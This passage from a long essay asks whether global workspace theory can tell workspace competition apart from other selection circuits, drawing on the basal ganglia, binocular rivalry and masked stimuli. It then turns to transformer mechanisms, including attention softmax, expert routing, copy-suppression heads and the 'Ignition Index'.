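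Sites that preferred opposite directions were often only about 0.4 millimetres apart. A scan averages over both, so if one group becomes more active as the other becomes less active, the total may hardly change. Kapoor and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the scans finding so little. However, average activity rose sharply when a new image appeared but showed no burst when perception switched by itself. Kapoor and colleagues point out that imprecise timing could have blurred a burst. If there was no burst, new content can replace old content in prefrontal cortex without the burst that workspace theorists predicted in the Cogitate test.

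Eye movements are another possible explanation, because they always followed the direction the monkey saw. In a control experiment, the monkeys kept their eyes still while watching one moving pattern, and the prefrontal neurons' responses still depended on its direction. Eye movements are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the control did not include rivalry.

Block has a different objection, which *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* calls the "bored monkey" problem. An animal with nothing to do may start thinking about what it sees, and upward and downward movement may prompt different thoughts. Prefrontal activity would then change with perception without being part of it. Block prefers experiments like Brascamp and colleagues', in which a switch gives the viewer nothing new to think about. But that also makes them a poor test of the workspace theory, because if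 two images lead to the same reports and thoughts, the workspace may have no new content to broadcast when one replaces the other.

Some evidence suggests that frontal cortex influences when perception switches. *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* cites an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex slowed the alternation between interpretations of an ambiguous image. This doesn't show that prefrontal cortex decides which interpretation a person sees, and attention could explain the slowing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, concludes that reporting adds frontal activity, but that failing to find such activity does not refute prefrontal theories. It also notes that without a report, researchers do not know what the participant experienced.

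### One competition or several

Rivalry can occur between patterns as well as between the eyes. Logothetis describes an experiment that cuts a pattern of circles and a pattern of lines in half and recombines them so that each eye sees half of each. People still tend to see complete circles alternating with complete lines, so the brain must group the halves across the eyes before one pattern dominates. Li and colleagues discuss experiments that swap the two images between the eyes several times a second. Depending on the timing, people either keep seeing one image as it moves from eye to eye or see whatever one eye receives.

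Blake and Logothetis (2002) proposed that rivalry involves a series of processes at different levels of the visual system, and most later evidence fits this view. Signals from the two eyes compete in early visual cortex, patterns compete at later stages, and attention strengthens whichever pattern is dominant. The experiments with invisible stripes and anaesthetised monkeys suggest that competition between the eyes can continue without awareness, so winning it is not sufficient for conscious access.

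The face area of Block's patient G.K. responded strongly to a face he denied seeing, so strong activity at a late visual stage was apparently not enough for access. Although he was only one patient with a brain injury, his case is some evidence against the view that an image becomes conscious by winning the last contest, in the temporal lobe, where nearly all the neurons follow what the monkey sees. Rivalry in an awake animal cannot test this view, because the winning image also reaches the prefrontal cortex.

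Brascamp and colleagues' viewers could see and describe the image in front of them, but could not tell when one eye's image had replaced the other's. They saw the image that won the local competition, but a change of winner made no difference to anything they could report.

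## Which features separate workspace competition from other selection

An image can win a competition in visual cortex without the viewer having access to the change, so competition alone is not enough for access. Some feature that accompanies competition may be enough. We can test candidate features against three of the cases described so far, each of which involves competition and plausibly lacks access: the movement loop through the basal ganglia, the early visual area V1 in anaesthetised animals, and stimuli that awake people do not report seeing.

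### Nine candidate features

If one of these cases has a feature, that feature cannot be sufficient for access, although it may still be necessary.

| Feature | Motor loop of the basal ganglia | V1 under anaesthesia | Unseen stimuli in awake people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single winner | yes | sometimes | probably |
| Limited capacity | yes | yes | unclear |
| Abrupt transition | in models | unclear | unclear |
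| Wide range of competitors | yes | no | no |
| Selects a content, not just a permission | mostly no | yes | yes |
| Many kinds of consumer | no | no | a few |
| Persists after the input ends | only with help from the cortex | briefly | briefly |
| Use in new tasks | only after learning | no | only under a conscious instruction |
| Control by current goals | yes | no | yes |

A single winner, limited capacity and control by current goals do not distinguish workspace competition from other kinds of selection. The basal ganglia usually release one action at a time, and hunger or thirst affects which one. Normalisation limits the total response of V1 neurons even under anaesthesia. Goals also affect what people do with stimuli they cannot see. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) describes a blindsight patient, GY, who responded faster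 and more accurately to a target in his blind field when a visible arrow had pointed to it, although he still said he could not see the target.

The evidence on abrupt transitions comes mainly from models. The single self-exciting unit described earlier jumps from 0 to 1 once its input passes a threshold, so abruptness alone is not enough to identify workspace competition. In basal ganglia models, an action likewise goes ahead once an output falls below a fixed level, but living basal ganglia may work more gradually.

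A wide range of competitors looks like a more promising distinguishing feature, though it may not be unique to the workspace. Contents from vision, hearing and memory can all compete for the workspace, but the basal ganglia also seem to handle very different kinds of action, such as eating and self-defence in rats without a cortex.

Selecting a content distinguishes the workspace from the motor loop. A rat with a silenced substantia nigra could still aim its bites, so the aim must have come from elsewhere. The distinction is not sharp, because which channel opens also carries some information. With ten possible actions, knowing which one the basal ganglia released provides up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But V1 represents the angle of a stripe under anaesthesia, and masked numbers can affect a response through their meaning, so selecting a content is not enough to identify workspace competition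 either.

None of the three cases clearly has the remaining features: many kinds of consumer, persistence and use in new tasks. Hormones in the blood reach many kinds of consumer outside the brain, and the self-exciting unit stays active after its input ends, so neither feature alone is sufficient for access. Use in new tasks is harder to find without access. The effect of unseen arrows can depend on a rule that changes from trial to trial, but the person has to see and understand the rule.

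An experiment by Kunde and colleagues, which Dehaene and colleagues also describe, illustrates this limit. After a trial on which two stimuli call for different responses, people usually guard more carefully against conflict on the next trial. In the experiment, people made this change of strategy when they had seen the conflicting stimulus but not when it was masked. Once they had made the change, the extra control affected masked and visible stimuli alike.

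The motor loop has a single winner, limited capacity, varied competitors and control by goals, so even together those four features do not separate workspace competition from other selection. None of the three brain cases selects a content that reaches many kinds of consumer, persists and can be used in new tasks. These features concern what wins and what happens to it afterwards, so the competition for the workspace could be ordinary and differ only in what the brain can do with the winner.

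### Published criteria and the basal ganglia

Dehaene and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of processing by the strength of a stimulus and the attention it receives. A masked prime is subliminal, meaning it is too weak to trigger ignition even if the person attends to it. A strong stimulus that lacks attention is preconscious. Local loops keep it active for a few hundred milliseconds, and it can still reach the workspace if attention turns to it in time. The second target missed in an attentional blink is preconscious, and for about 180 milliseconds an unseen word can produce almost the same response in visual areas as a seen one. When a strong stimulus receives attention, processing usually becomes conscious.

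*Levels of processing during non-conscious perception* similarly concludes that strength and attention are both necessary. Dehaene and colleagues allow that the two together may not always be enough. They also require vigilance, meaning that the person is awake enough for the cortex to respond properly, which excludes V1 under anaesthesia.

Signals in the basal ganglia don't fit easily into any of these categories, because more strength or attention would not obviously make them reportable. But Dehaene and colleagues also hold that information is accessible only if groups of excitatory neurons represent it explicitly and have two-way connections with workspace neurons. They suggest that this may explain why people have no access to the systems beneath the cortex that control breathing and posture.

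They do not mention the basal ganglia there, but the requirement seems to exclude them because the striatum and the output nuclei both send inhibitory signals. The subthalamic nucleus is excitatory, but it acts on the cortex mainly through those output nuclei.

The reason for excluding inhibitory neurons is less obvious, because the loop from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back could help sustain activity by disinhibition. The best reason may be that disinhibition relies on another source of excitation. The basal ganglia can let the thalamus fire but cannot supply the signal that the thalamus passes on. In that case, requiring excitatory neurons is partly a way of requiring neurons that supply content rather than only allow other neurons to fire.

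The other published criteria do not depend on cell type. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, assess AI systems using indicators drawn from several theories. Their four indicators for global workspace theory are:

- specialised systems that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, a bottleneck and selective attention
- broadcast of the workspace's contents to all of the specialised systems
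- attention that depends on the workspace's current state, so that it can call on different systems in turn to perform a complex task

The motor loop of the basal ganglia arguably has the parallel systems and the bottleneck. It fails the broadcast requirement because its output goes to a limited set of motor areas and mainly releases them from inhibition. It also does not clearly have the last indicator, although the basal ganglia may help the prefrontal cortex move from one step of a task to the next.

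*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a later paper by Butlin and many of the same colleagues (online 2025, print 2026), uses indicators to inform judgements of how likely a system is to be conscious. On this approach, the basal ganglia, which have two of the four workspace indicators, are a reason to give those two little weight when the others are missing. Having those two indicators does not by itself make the basal ganglia a counterexample.

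Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, propose four conditions that they consider necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness if global workspace theory is correct. They think any artificial system that meets these conditions would also have access consciousness. First, the system must contain modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' representations must compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace must influence the outcome. Third, the workspace must maintain and manipulate the representations, including by making them more coherent. Fourth, it must broadcast the results to "sufficiently many" modules.

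The condition about maintaining and manipulating representations most clearly excludes the basal ganglia. The broadcast condition probably does too, but this is harder to establish because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not specify how many modules are enough. In O'Reilly and Frank's model of working memory, the prefrontal cortex stores the contents and the striatum controls when they change. Together, they come closer to meeting the conditions, with the basal ganglia as the bottleneck. The basal ganglia would then be part of a workspace, but not a workspace by themselves.

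*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that disrupting a workspace should disrupt several of the functions that depend on it. Researchers could test for this in brains as well as in language models, and surgery on the pallidum comes close to such a test. The surgery hardly affects patients' performance on cognitive tasks, which is evidence that the part operated on is not a workspace. Damage on both sides can have wider effects, but even patients with auto-activation deficit can reason when prompted, so they have not lost everything a workspace provides.

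### Tiny networks that meet the criteria

If these criteria exclude the basal ganglia, they might still admit something much simpler. Suppose one unit responds to a light and another to a tone. Each excites itself and inhibits the other:

x1' = −x1 + clip(2·x1 − 2·x2 + I1 + g1 − 0.5)

x2' = −x2 + clip(2·x2 − 2·x1 + I2 + g2 − 0.5)

The equations extend the one for the single self-exciting unit, and the new term, g, is a boost from the current goal. In this example, the light and the tone each have a strength of 0.4, too weak to activate either unit without a boost. If the goal adds 0.2 to the light, the light unit's excitation exceeds the threshold by 0.1 and its activity climbs to 1, while the tone unit stays at 0.

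After the light and the boost end, the light unit's self-excitation keeps it at 1. A new tone with a strength of 1 now has no effect, because the light unit subtracts 2 from the tone unit's input. If both units connect to a motor, a lamp and a recorder, all three devices can respond to whichever unit wins.

This network has a single winner, room for one item, an abrupt transition, a selected content, persistence and control by a goal. It also has competitors from two senses and three different consumers. But a network of two equations and three devices does not plausibly have conscious access, so even together these features are not sufficient for it, at least if three consumers count as many. The network clearly lacks one feature, use in new tasks. The light can affect the motor only as the wiring allows, so someone would have to change the wiring to give it a new use.

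In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) use this kind of example against a range of theories. One of their networks has seven neurons, of which three compete, three provide input and one controls vigilance. These seven are enough for a winner-take-all competition with a stable, self-sustaining state, which some theories had linked to consciousness.

Herzog and colleagues also consider requirements a theorist might add to exclude such networks. Requiring attention would not exclude them, because attention needs only an extra input from a second group of neurons, which can be very small. Requiring cognition in general does not help, because a basic calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people can. Requiring a larger network does not help either, because there is no obvious reason to think that ten billion neurons in a line, each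 connected only to its neighbours, would be more capable of consciousness than three.

Complexity seems a better candidate, but Herzog and colleagues describe a network of nine neurons that scores highly on a published measure of it. The neurons form three groups of three, with weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of several bits, and the neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the next takes 50, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After p votes, the total time is

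100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds

which is always less than 200. On paper, three neurons can therefore agree on as many bits as a theorist requires in a fifth of a second. Real neurons could not keep halving the time, so the example is a challenge to the measure of complexity, not a design for a brain.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, apply the argument to global workspace theory. They say that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would meet the theory's criteria. Their large network argument is that billions of subsystems in one brain may have the structure of a workspace, so workspace theorists would need to explain why a person seems to have a single consciousness.

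If the theory is an account of conscious access, its defenders can reasonably reply that the motor, lamp and recorder do not reason, so the tiny network has no access in Block's sense. Most subsystems of the brain also lack access, because their outputs do not reach the systems that reason and plan. This requirement comes from the definition of access, so theorists did not invent it to escape the objection. However, Doerig and colleagues warn that an extra ingredient may explain more than the original mechanism. Here the kind of system that receives the output excludes the small network, and the competition contributes very little.

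The reply is weaker if the theory is about experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that their conditions may leave something out, perhaps the capacity to think, to act as an agent or to have a point of view. They ask anyone who proposes such a condition to show that consciousness science supports it and that it excludes the system being judged. They argue that none of these proposals would exclude language agents, programs that combine a language model with stores for beliefs, goals and plans.

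Requiring a system's parts to be intelligent does not obviously solve the problem either. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* imagines a company where ten employees email daily reports to their boss, who emails back decisions. The boss has access to the employees' information and everyone can reason, but it would still be surprising if the company had experiences of its own.

### How closely a system must match the human brain

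Theorists could exclude both the tiny network and the company by requiring a system to share more details of the human brain. They would then face what Henry Shevlin, in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), calls the specificity problem. Scientists develop most theories of consciousness by studying people, but animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture, so a theory has to specify which human details matter.

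In the 2022 blog post *The specificity problem*, SelfAwarePatterns asks how simple information sharing can be under global workspace theory, and whether a system also needs particular human modules, such as those for planning, self-awareness or memory of past events. Dehaene and colleagues require very specific wiring. If that requirement applied to every possible system, a machine without excitatory neurons could never have access, even if it could reason, plan and report what it had selected.

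With looser requirements, the small networks qualify again. Doerig and colleagues describe this dilemma for higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when a person represents themselves as being in it. If any computation with two stages counts as such a representation, simple programs qualify as conscious. If only human thinking counts, the theory does not explain which other systems could be conscious. Defining "broadcast" raises the same dilemma, because the definition could include three wires to three devices or require the long-range connections of a human cortex.

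Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to settle the details in two ways, and both lead them towards looser requirements. They first consider what consciousness is useful for, which they think is helping a system decide which information is important, form a coherent picture of the world, coordinate different processes and correct errors. They see no reason why these benefits should require broadcast to every module or the particular kind of ignition found in the brain.

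Usefulness does not reliably distinguish workspace competition from other selection, because unconscious mechanisms can provide some of the same benefits. The basal ganglia, for example, help prioritize urgent actions and prevent incompatible ones from running together. A theorist would need to show that the workspace does something these mechanisms cannot, such as using the same information to solve an unfamiliar problem.

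Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use thought experiments that change one feature of a conscious system. They think a person whose working memory expanded from seven items to ten thousand would become conscious of much more, so they reject limited capacity as a requirement. They also imagine adding a module that sends information to the workspace but receives none back. The addition seems unlikely to remove consciousness, so they require broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules instead of all of them.

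These thought experiments test whether a feature is necessary, while contrast cases test whether it is sufficient. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right about the expanded memory, a very small capacity is neither necessary nor sufficient. However, ten thousand items is still a limit, so the example does not show that a conscious system could have no limit. The person also still has a human brain with all its other connections, so the example does not show whether a workspace with unlimited room would produce access in a system built from scratch.

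### Degrees of broadcast

The phrase "sufficiently many" is also a problem because the number of consumers can vary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame. A content becomes conscious by gaining influence in the brain, and it can have more or less influence. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, a draft from a book, Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts this with Dehaene's view that a content either ignites and becomes available throughout the workspace or stays out. On Dennett's view, there is no single workspace, and a content may reach some processes without reaching others.

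Schwitzgebel gives examples that seem to fit Dennett's view. Some visual illusions make one object look larger than another of the same size, yet people open their fingers by the correct amount when they reach for it. Accurate size information guides the hand but not the person's verbal report. People also adjust their posture using several sources of information that they cannot fully describe. Skilled movements in sport may combine information in a similar way.

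If Dennett is right, the basal ganglia and the workspace differ in degree, by how widely they share information. An unseen number that prepares a hand response would reach a few systems, while a number the person can name, remember and add to another would reach many. Whether the unseen number has access would then have no clear yes-or-no answer. The features in the table could still describe the difference, but there would be no threshold for how many systems must use the information before it becomes conscious.

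Schwitzgebel notes that defenders of ignition can allow some unconscious communication between modules and a few borderline cases. They can also reply that people may have brief or subtle experiences that they don't report well. The all-or-none ratings in the attentional-blink experiment support a fairly sharp boundary, although visibility rose gradually when masked words appeared alone. The evidence supports a threshold for entering the workspace better than it supports the claim that every content then reaches the same set of consumers.

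A mental state may also have wide influence without being conscious. Schwitzgebel suggests that a speaker's wish to impress colleagues could affect their words, gestures and choice of examples throughout a talk, although they rarely think about it. Implicit racist assumptions might likewise influence someone's mood, expressions and actions. If these states are unconscious, then even in a human brain, a state can have many kinds of systems that use it without being conscious.

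A workspace theorist could reply that such a state has wide effects without being available for reasoning or report. Schwitzgebel thinks adding an introspection requirement is risky. If some widely available states cannot be introspected, the theorist must either call them conscious anyway or make introspection the real test, which would turn the theory into a higher-order one.

The speaker's wish affects many processes, but it lacks access in Block's sense if the speaker cannot use it as a premise in reasoning. If the speaker could use it as soon as they turned their attention to it, the wish resembles a preconscious stimulus. Both cases depend on which processes can use the content rather than how many it influences.

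### The circularity objection

A more basic objection is that this approach makes the theory true by definition. Scientists identify conscious contents by asking people what they are aware of. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe the task of cognitive neuroscience as finding the mental representations and brain states that go with such reports. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* states that the field increasingly uses subjective reports as a defining criterion, whereas an older tradition demanded objective measures of what people could detect.

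The basal ganglia cannot produce reports on their own. If scientists call a circuit unconscious because it cannot report, they are bound to find that consciousness depends on connections to the systems that produce reports. We would then expect the workspace, but not the basal ganglia, to meet their criterion for consciousness.

Access is a relation between a content and the systems that use it, so adding a connection can create it. This is a serious problem for any claim about experience. Suppose an electrode detected which action a person's basal ganglia had released, and a speaker announced it. The person would gain access to this information by hearing it, although nothing inside the basal ganglia had changed. It would be much stranger if the new connection also created an experience inside the basal ganglia, and any experience already there would have gone undetected.

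The problem is less serious for conscious access, because report is part of what the term means. The scientific question is what else goes with report. Report, reasoning and flexible control could have turned out to depend on separate mechanisms, or to increase gradually as a stimulus became stronger. In Kunde and colleagues' experiment, people became more careful after conflicts they saw but not after conflicts they missed. This is evidence of a link between report and flexible control that the definition does not guarantee, because the experiment measured carefulness from people's performance on the next trial rather than from what they said.

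The basal ganglia are a clearer example of a selection circuit, but masked stimuli are better contrast cases because they don't require a comparison with a circuit that never produces reports. In the masking experiments, a person who misses a digit on one trial can report an identical digit on another, so the ability to speak cannot explain why they reported only one.

Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, point out that verbal report and intentional control are difficult to use as measures of consciousness in infants and people with brain damage, and may not be valid even where they can be used. Dehaene and colleagues accept nonverbal reports, such as button presses, which helps with some animals and patients. But they doubt that science can currently establish whether someone had an experience they could not report. If they are right, experiments that rely on reports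 cannot rule out an experience confined to the basal ganglia, and the table can only help explain why the person would have no access to it.

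## Selection and suppression circuits inside transformers

Neuroscientists can seldom trace everything a selection circuit in the brain affects. Tracing these effects is easier in a language model, because researchers can read and change every number the model computes. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one.

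At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer adds two things:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

Several attention heads produce the attention output by bringing in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

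The residual stream is a little like Baars's blackboard, since all later layers can read what one layer writes. But layers write by adding, so new content need not displace old content. Most of the competition happens inside the components that compute what to add.

### Attention as a competition

At the current position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. Each comparison gives a score, y. Each position also has a value, which is the content the head can pass on. The head turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, then adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

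weight_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

| Position | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Larger differences between the scores bring the result closer to winner-take-all, but no weight ever reaches zero.

Bogacz and Gurney's model of the basal ganglia uses the same function, so three actions with evidence of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities equal to the weights in the table. But that model selects an action only once its probability is high enough, whereas an attention head immediately passes on a blend of all the values, even if the weights are nearly equal.

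Softmax is also closely related to normalisation in visual cortex. If each score y_i is n times the logarithm of a neuron's drive D_i, then exp(y_i) equals D_i^n, and the softmax weights follow the normalisation equation without its constant, s^n. That constant acts like an extra competitor that takes a share of the total but contributes nothing. Some transformers seem to learn a substitute for it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that Llama models in particular use the first token as an "attention sink", which can absorb weight when no other position is relevant.

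Attention weights must add up to 1, so attention has a limited total to distribute, and it selects some content over the rest. V1 has both features even under anaesthesia. Competition in attention is also very local, because each head runs its own. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model in which researchers have studied many of these circuits, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it runs 144 separate competitions at every position. If each were a competition for a workspace, the model would have far too many workspaces, which is the problem Doerig and colleagues raised for the brain.

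### Routing and inhibition by design

Many large models also select which parts of the network to use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer. For each token, the two with the highest scores run and the other six do no computation. Softmax turns the two scores into weights for the experts' outputs, so scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

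Here the experts compete, rather than the contents. The chosen experts receive the token's information, transform it, and add the result to the residual stream. The router affects which experts receive the information and how much weight their outputs get, but it does not supply the information. The basal ganglia are similar in this respect, and in both cases the choice carries a little information. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight, so knowing which pair was chosen provides at most log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. Routing is also nearly the opposite of broadcast, because it sends a content to a few processes and withholds it from the rest.

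Engineers can build in lateral inhibition just as easily. The usual activation functions in MLPs treat each unit separately, so a strongly active unit does not suppress its neighbours. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried an alternative called the Softmax Linear Unit, which multiplies each unit's activity by its softmax weight:

output_i = x_i × exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

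A softmax linear unit multiplies each activity by its softmax, so activities of 3, 2 and 1 become 2.00, 0.49 and 0.09. The strongest unit goes from 1.5 times as active as the second to about four times. Elhage and colleagues used this to make units easier to interpret, and the share that people could readily understand rose from 35% to 60%. They had to add another normalisation step to restore the model's performance, and suspected that this step let some of the harder-to-interpret features back in.

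The closest comparison is lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab's eye, which exaggerates differences between neighbouring receptors. Changing the activation function adds competition to every MLP but does not change where the MLPs send their output, so it would be odd if this alone gave a model conscious access.

### Circuits that suppress a word

Training also produces selection circuits that nobody designed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced one in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

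Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that produce most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to change the queries of a third group, the name movers, so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then put about 59% of their attention on "Mary" and raise its score in the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences about other people, the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank.

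The two names compete for the attention of the name mover heads, and a signal from elsewhere biases the competition, much as visual attention biases the competition between two bars in area V4. The losing name, "John", is still in the residual stream at its own positions, where other heads can use it.

Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation for head 10.7. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

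McDougall and colleagues tested the two parts of this mechanism across the model's vocabulary. For about 96% of tokens, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other token. For about 85%, attending to the token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

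The head can make one word more likely just by suppressing another, which is disinhibition, as in the crab's eye. Suppose the only candidates are "love", "war" and "peace", with final scores of 3, 2.5 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If the head subtracts 2 from the score of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 0.69, although its own score has not changed.

Copy suppression also resembles the way the brain holds back a response to a masked arrow, in that neither needs a rival response. Head 10.7 suppresses a word because earlier layers have begun to favour it, whatever the alternatives are. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the main name movers, the negative heads had less to suppress, so they lowered the correct name's score less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the model's recovery from the damage.

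The suppressing head improved the model's predictions mostly through its direct effect on the final scores, rather than through its effect on later layers. The circuit is closer to the motor loop of the basal ganglia than to a workspace, since it mainly affects which response the model produces.

### Stored facts against the prompt

A model may also have to choose between a fact it learned in training and a conflicting claim in the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer from the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases. The attention heads that helped the true answer mainly lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising the score of "Apple".

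These heads again included 10.7 and 11.10. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B. They also found that GPT-2 small could give the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts, so they built a cleaner set. They then replaced the repeated sentence in the prompt with a question, and tried a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had to choose different attention heads.

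| Model and type of prompt | True answers before the change | True answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | 15% | 22% |

The percentages for GPT-2 small exclude answers that were neither the true answer nor the prompt's false one. After the change, these made up about a third of all answers to questions. Copy suppression would explain this, because suppressing "Google" favors the next most likely word, which need not be "Apple". The supposed contest between memory and prompt therefore comes partly from heads that suppress copying in general.

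Changing the wording of the prompt helped GPT-2 small about as much as changing the heads. The original result also varied by subject and was strongest for cars and electronics, where product names such as "Microsoft Office 2007" often contain the answer. In Llama, the competition was still visible but no small set of heads seemed to control it, either because control is spread across more heads or because the method misses the important ones.

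*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares copies of the same model trained from different random initializations. The heads varied considerably between copies, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream was more consistent. Head 10.7 may therefore be specific to one trained network, even if many models suppress copying in some way.

The conflict between "Apple" and "Google" resembles the one that lateral inhibition settled without the workspace in Dehaene's 1998 simulation of the Stroop task. These experiments measured only which word came next, so they don't establish that a language model reports the winning word by outputting it. A circuit could copy a word straight to the output without making it available for reasoning or other tasks, just as a masked number can move a person's hand without their knowing why.

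### Learned gating

A transformer can also learn to do what O'Reilly and Frank's model of the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex does. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers, four heads in total and no MLPs. At each step, it received a symbol, a label for one of two memory registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It had to tell whether the symbol matched the last one stored in that register.

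In a model that performed perfectly, the second layer put 86.8% of its attention on steps with a "store" instruction and only 0.4% on steps with "ignore". Traylor and colleagues then changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys of one step and changed nothing else. The model's attention moved away from that step every time. When they changed the register in the query instead, attention moved to the symbol in the other register. The keys therefore acted as an input gate, which controls what counts as stored, and the queries as an output gate, which controls what the model retrieves.

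Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models, of which five were perfect and the rest got between 94% and 99.99% of answers right. Some of the imperfect models did poorly on the tests for gating, with scores as low as 49%, so they probably relied on a method other than gating.

The likeness to the brain model is also incomplete. In O'Reilly and Frank's model, opening the gate replaces the old content of a stripe. The transformer keeps every symbol in the sequence, even those the trained heads do not retrieve. The symbols compete for retrieval rather than for space in a small store, and the winner affects only the answer "same" or "different". The closest brain case is the loop between the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex, but the transformer lacks the limited store that makes this loop a plausible gate to the workspace.

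### The Ignition Index

None of these circuits obviously produces ignition. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for it in 12 models. At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read linguistic information from the residual stream, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. To weaken the input, as masking does in experiments on people, Rahbar replaced some of the tokens with blanks. An S-shaped curve then described how the probe's accuracy rose from layer to layer:

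accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β × (layer − midpoint)))

The index, β, is the steepness of the curve. It averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers, which Rahbar calls feedforward, and 68.7 for two Mamba models. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Rahbar concluded that attention provides something like a global broadcast and so produces sharper transitions. When Rahbar scrambled the labels the probes had to learn, the average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real linguistic information.

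Rahbar had set out four hypotheses in advance, and three were not confirmed as predicted:

- Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, should have had the highest index because ignition depends on recurrence. It scored 111.0, below the average for ordinary transformers. Rahbar then measured it across repetitions instead of layers and got 234.8.
- Larger models should have had steeper curves than smaller ones of the same family, but the index often peaked at a middle size or fell as size increased.
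- Stronger input should have produced steeper curves. In several models, the steepest curves came from weak or intermediate input.
- The index should have jumped during training when heads that continue repeated patterns appear, at around step 2,000. It jumped at step 256 in one model and showed no clear jump in another.

The difference between 130.0 and 68.7 is also less clear than it looks. The smaller Mamba model scored 111.5, higher than GPT-2 small (104.7) and the smallest Pythia model (60.5). About 23% of the fitted curves were too steep to measure and reached the maximum value Rahbar allowed, 300. Excluding them lowered the averages to 77.2 and 36.4, so they did not create the gap.

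Most of these values may describe rises too steep to measure. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers, where β is the index. That rise would take 0.06 of a layer at an index of 68.7 and 0.03 at 130.0. The probes take one measurement per layer, so they cannot distinguish the two. If depth runs from 0 to 1, as on Rahbar's graphs, an index of 130.0 still implies a rise within a single layer of a 24-layer model.

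Even a reliable measurement of steepness across layers would be weak evidence of ignition. If a single MLP computes whether a noun and verb agree, the probe's accuracy will jump at that layer whether or not anything else uses the result. Rahbar acknowledges that probes show what information is readable, not what the model uses, and did not test the effect of removing that information. In people, the evidence for ignition came from a different curve, which showed late brain activity rising steeply as a stimulus became easier to see.

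### Stable regions

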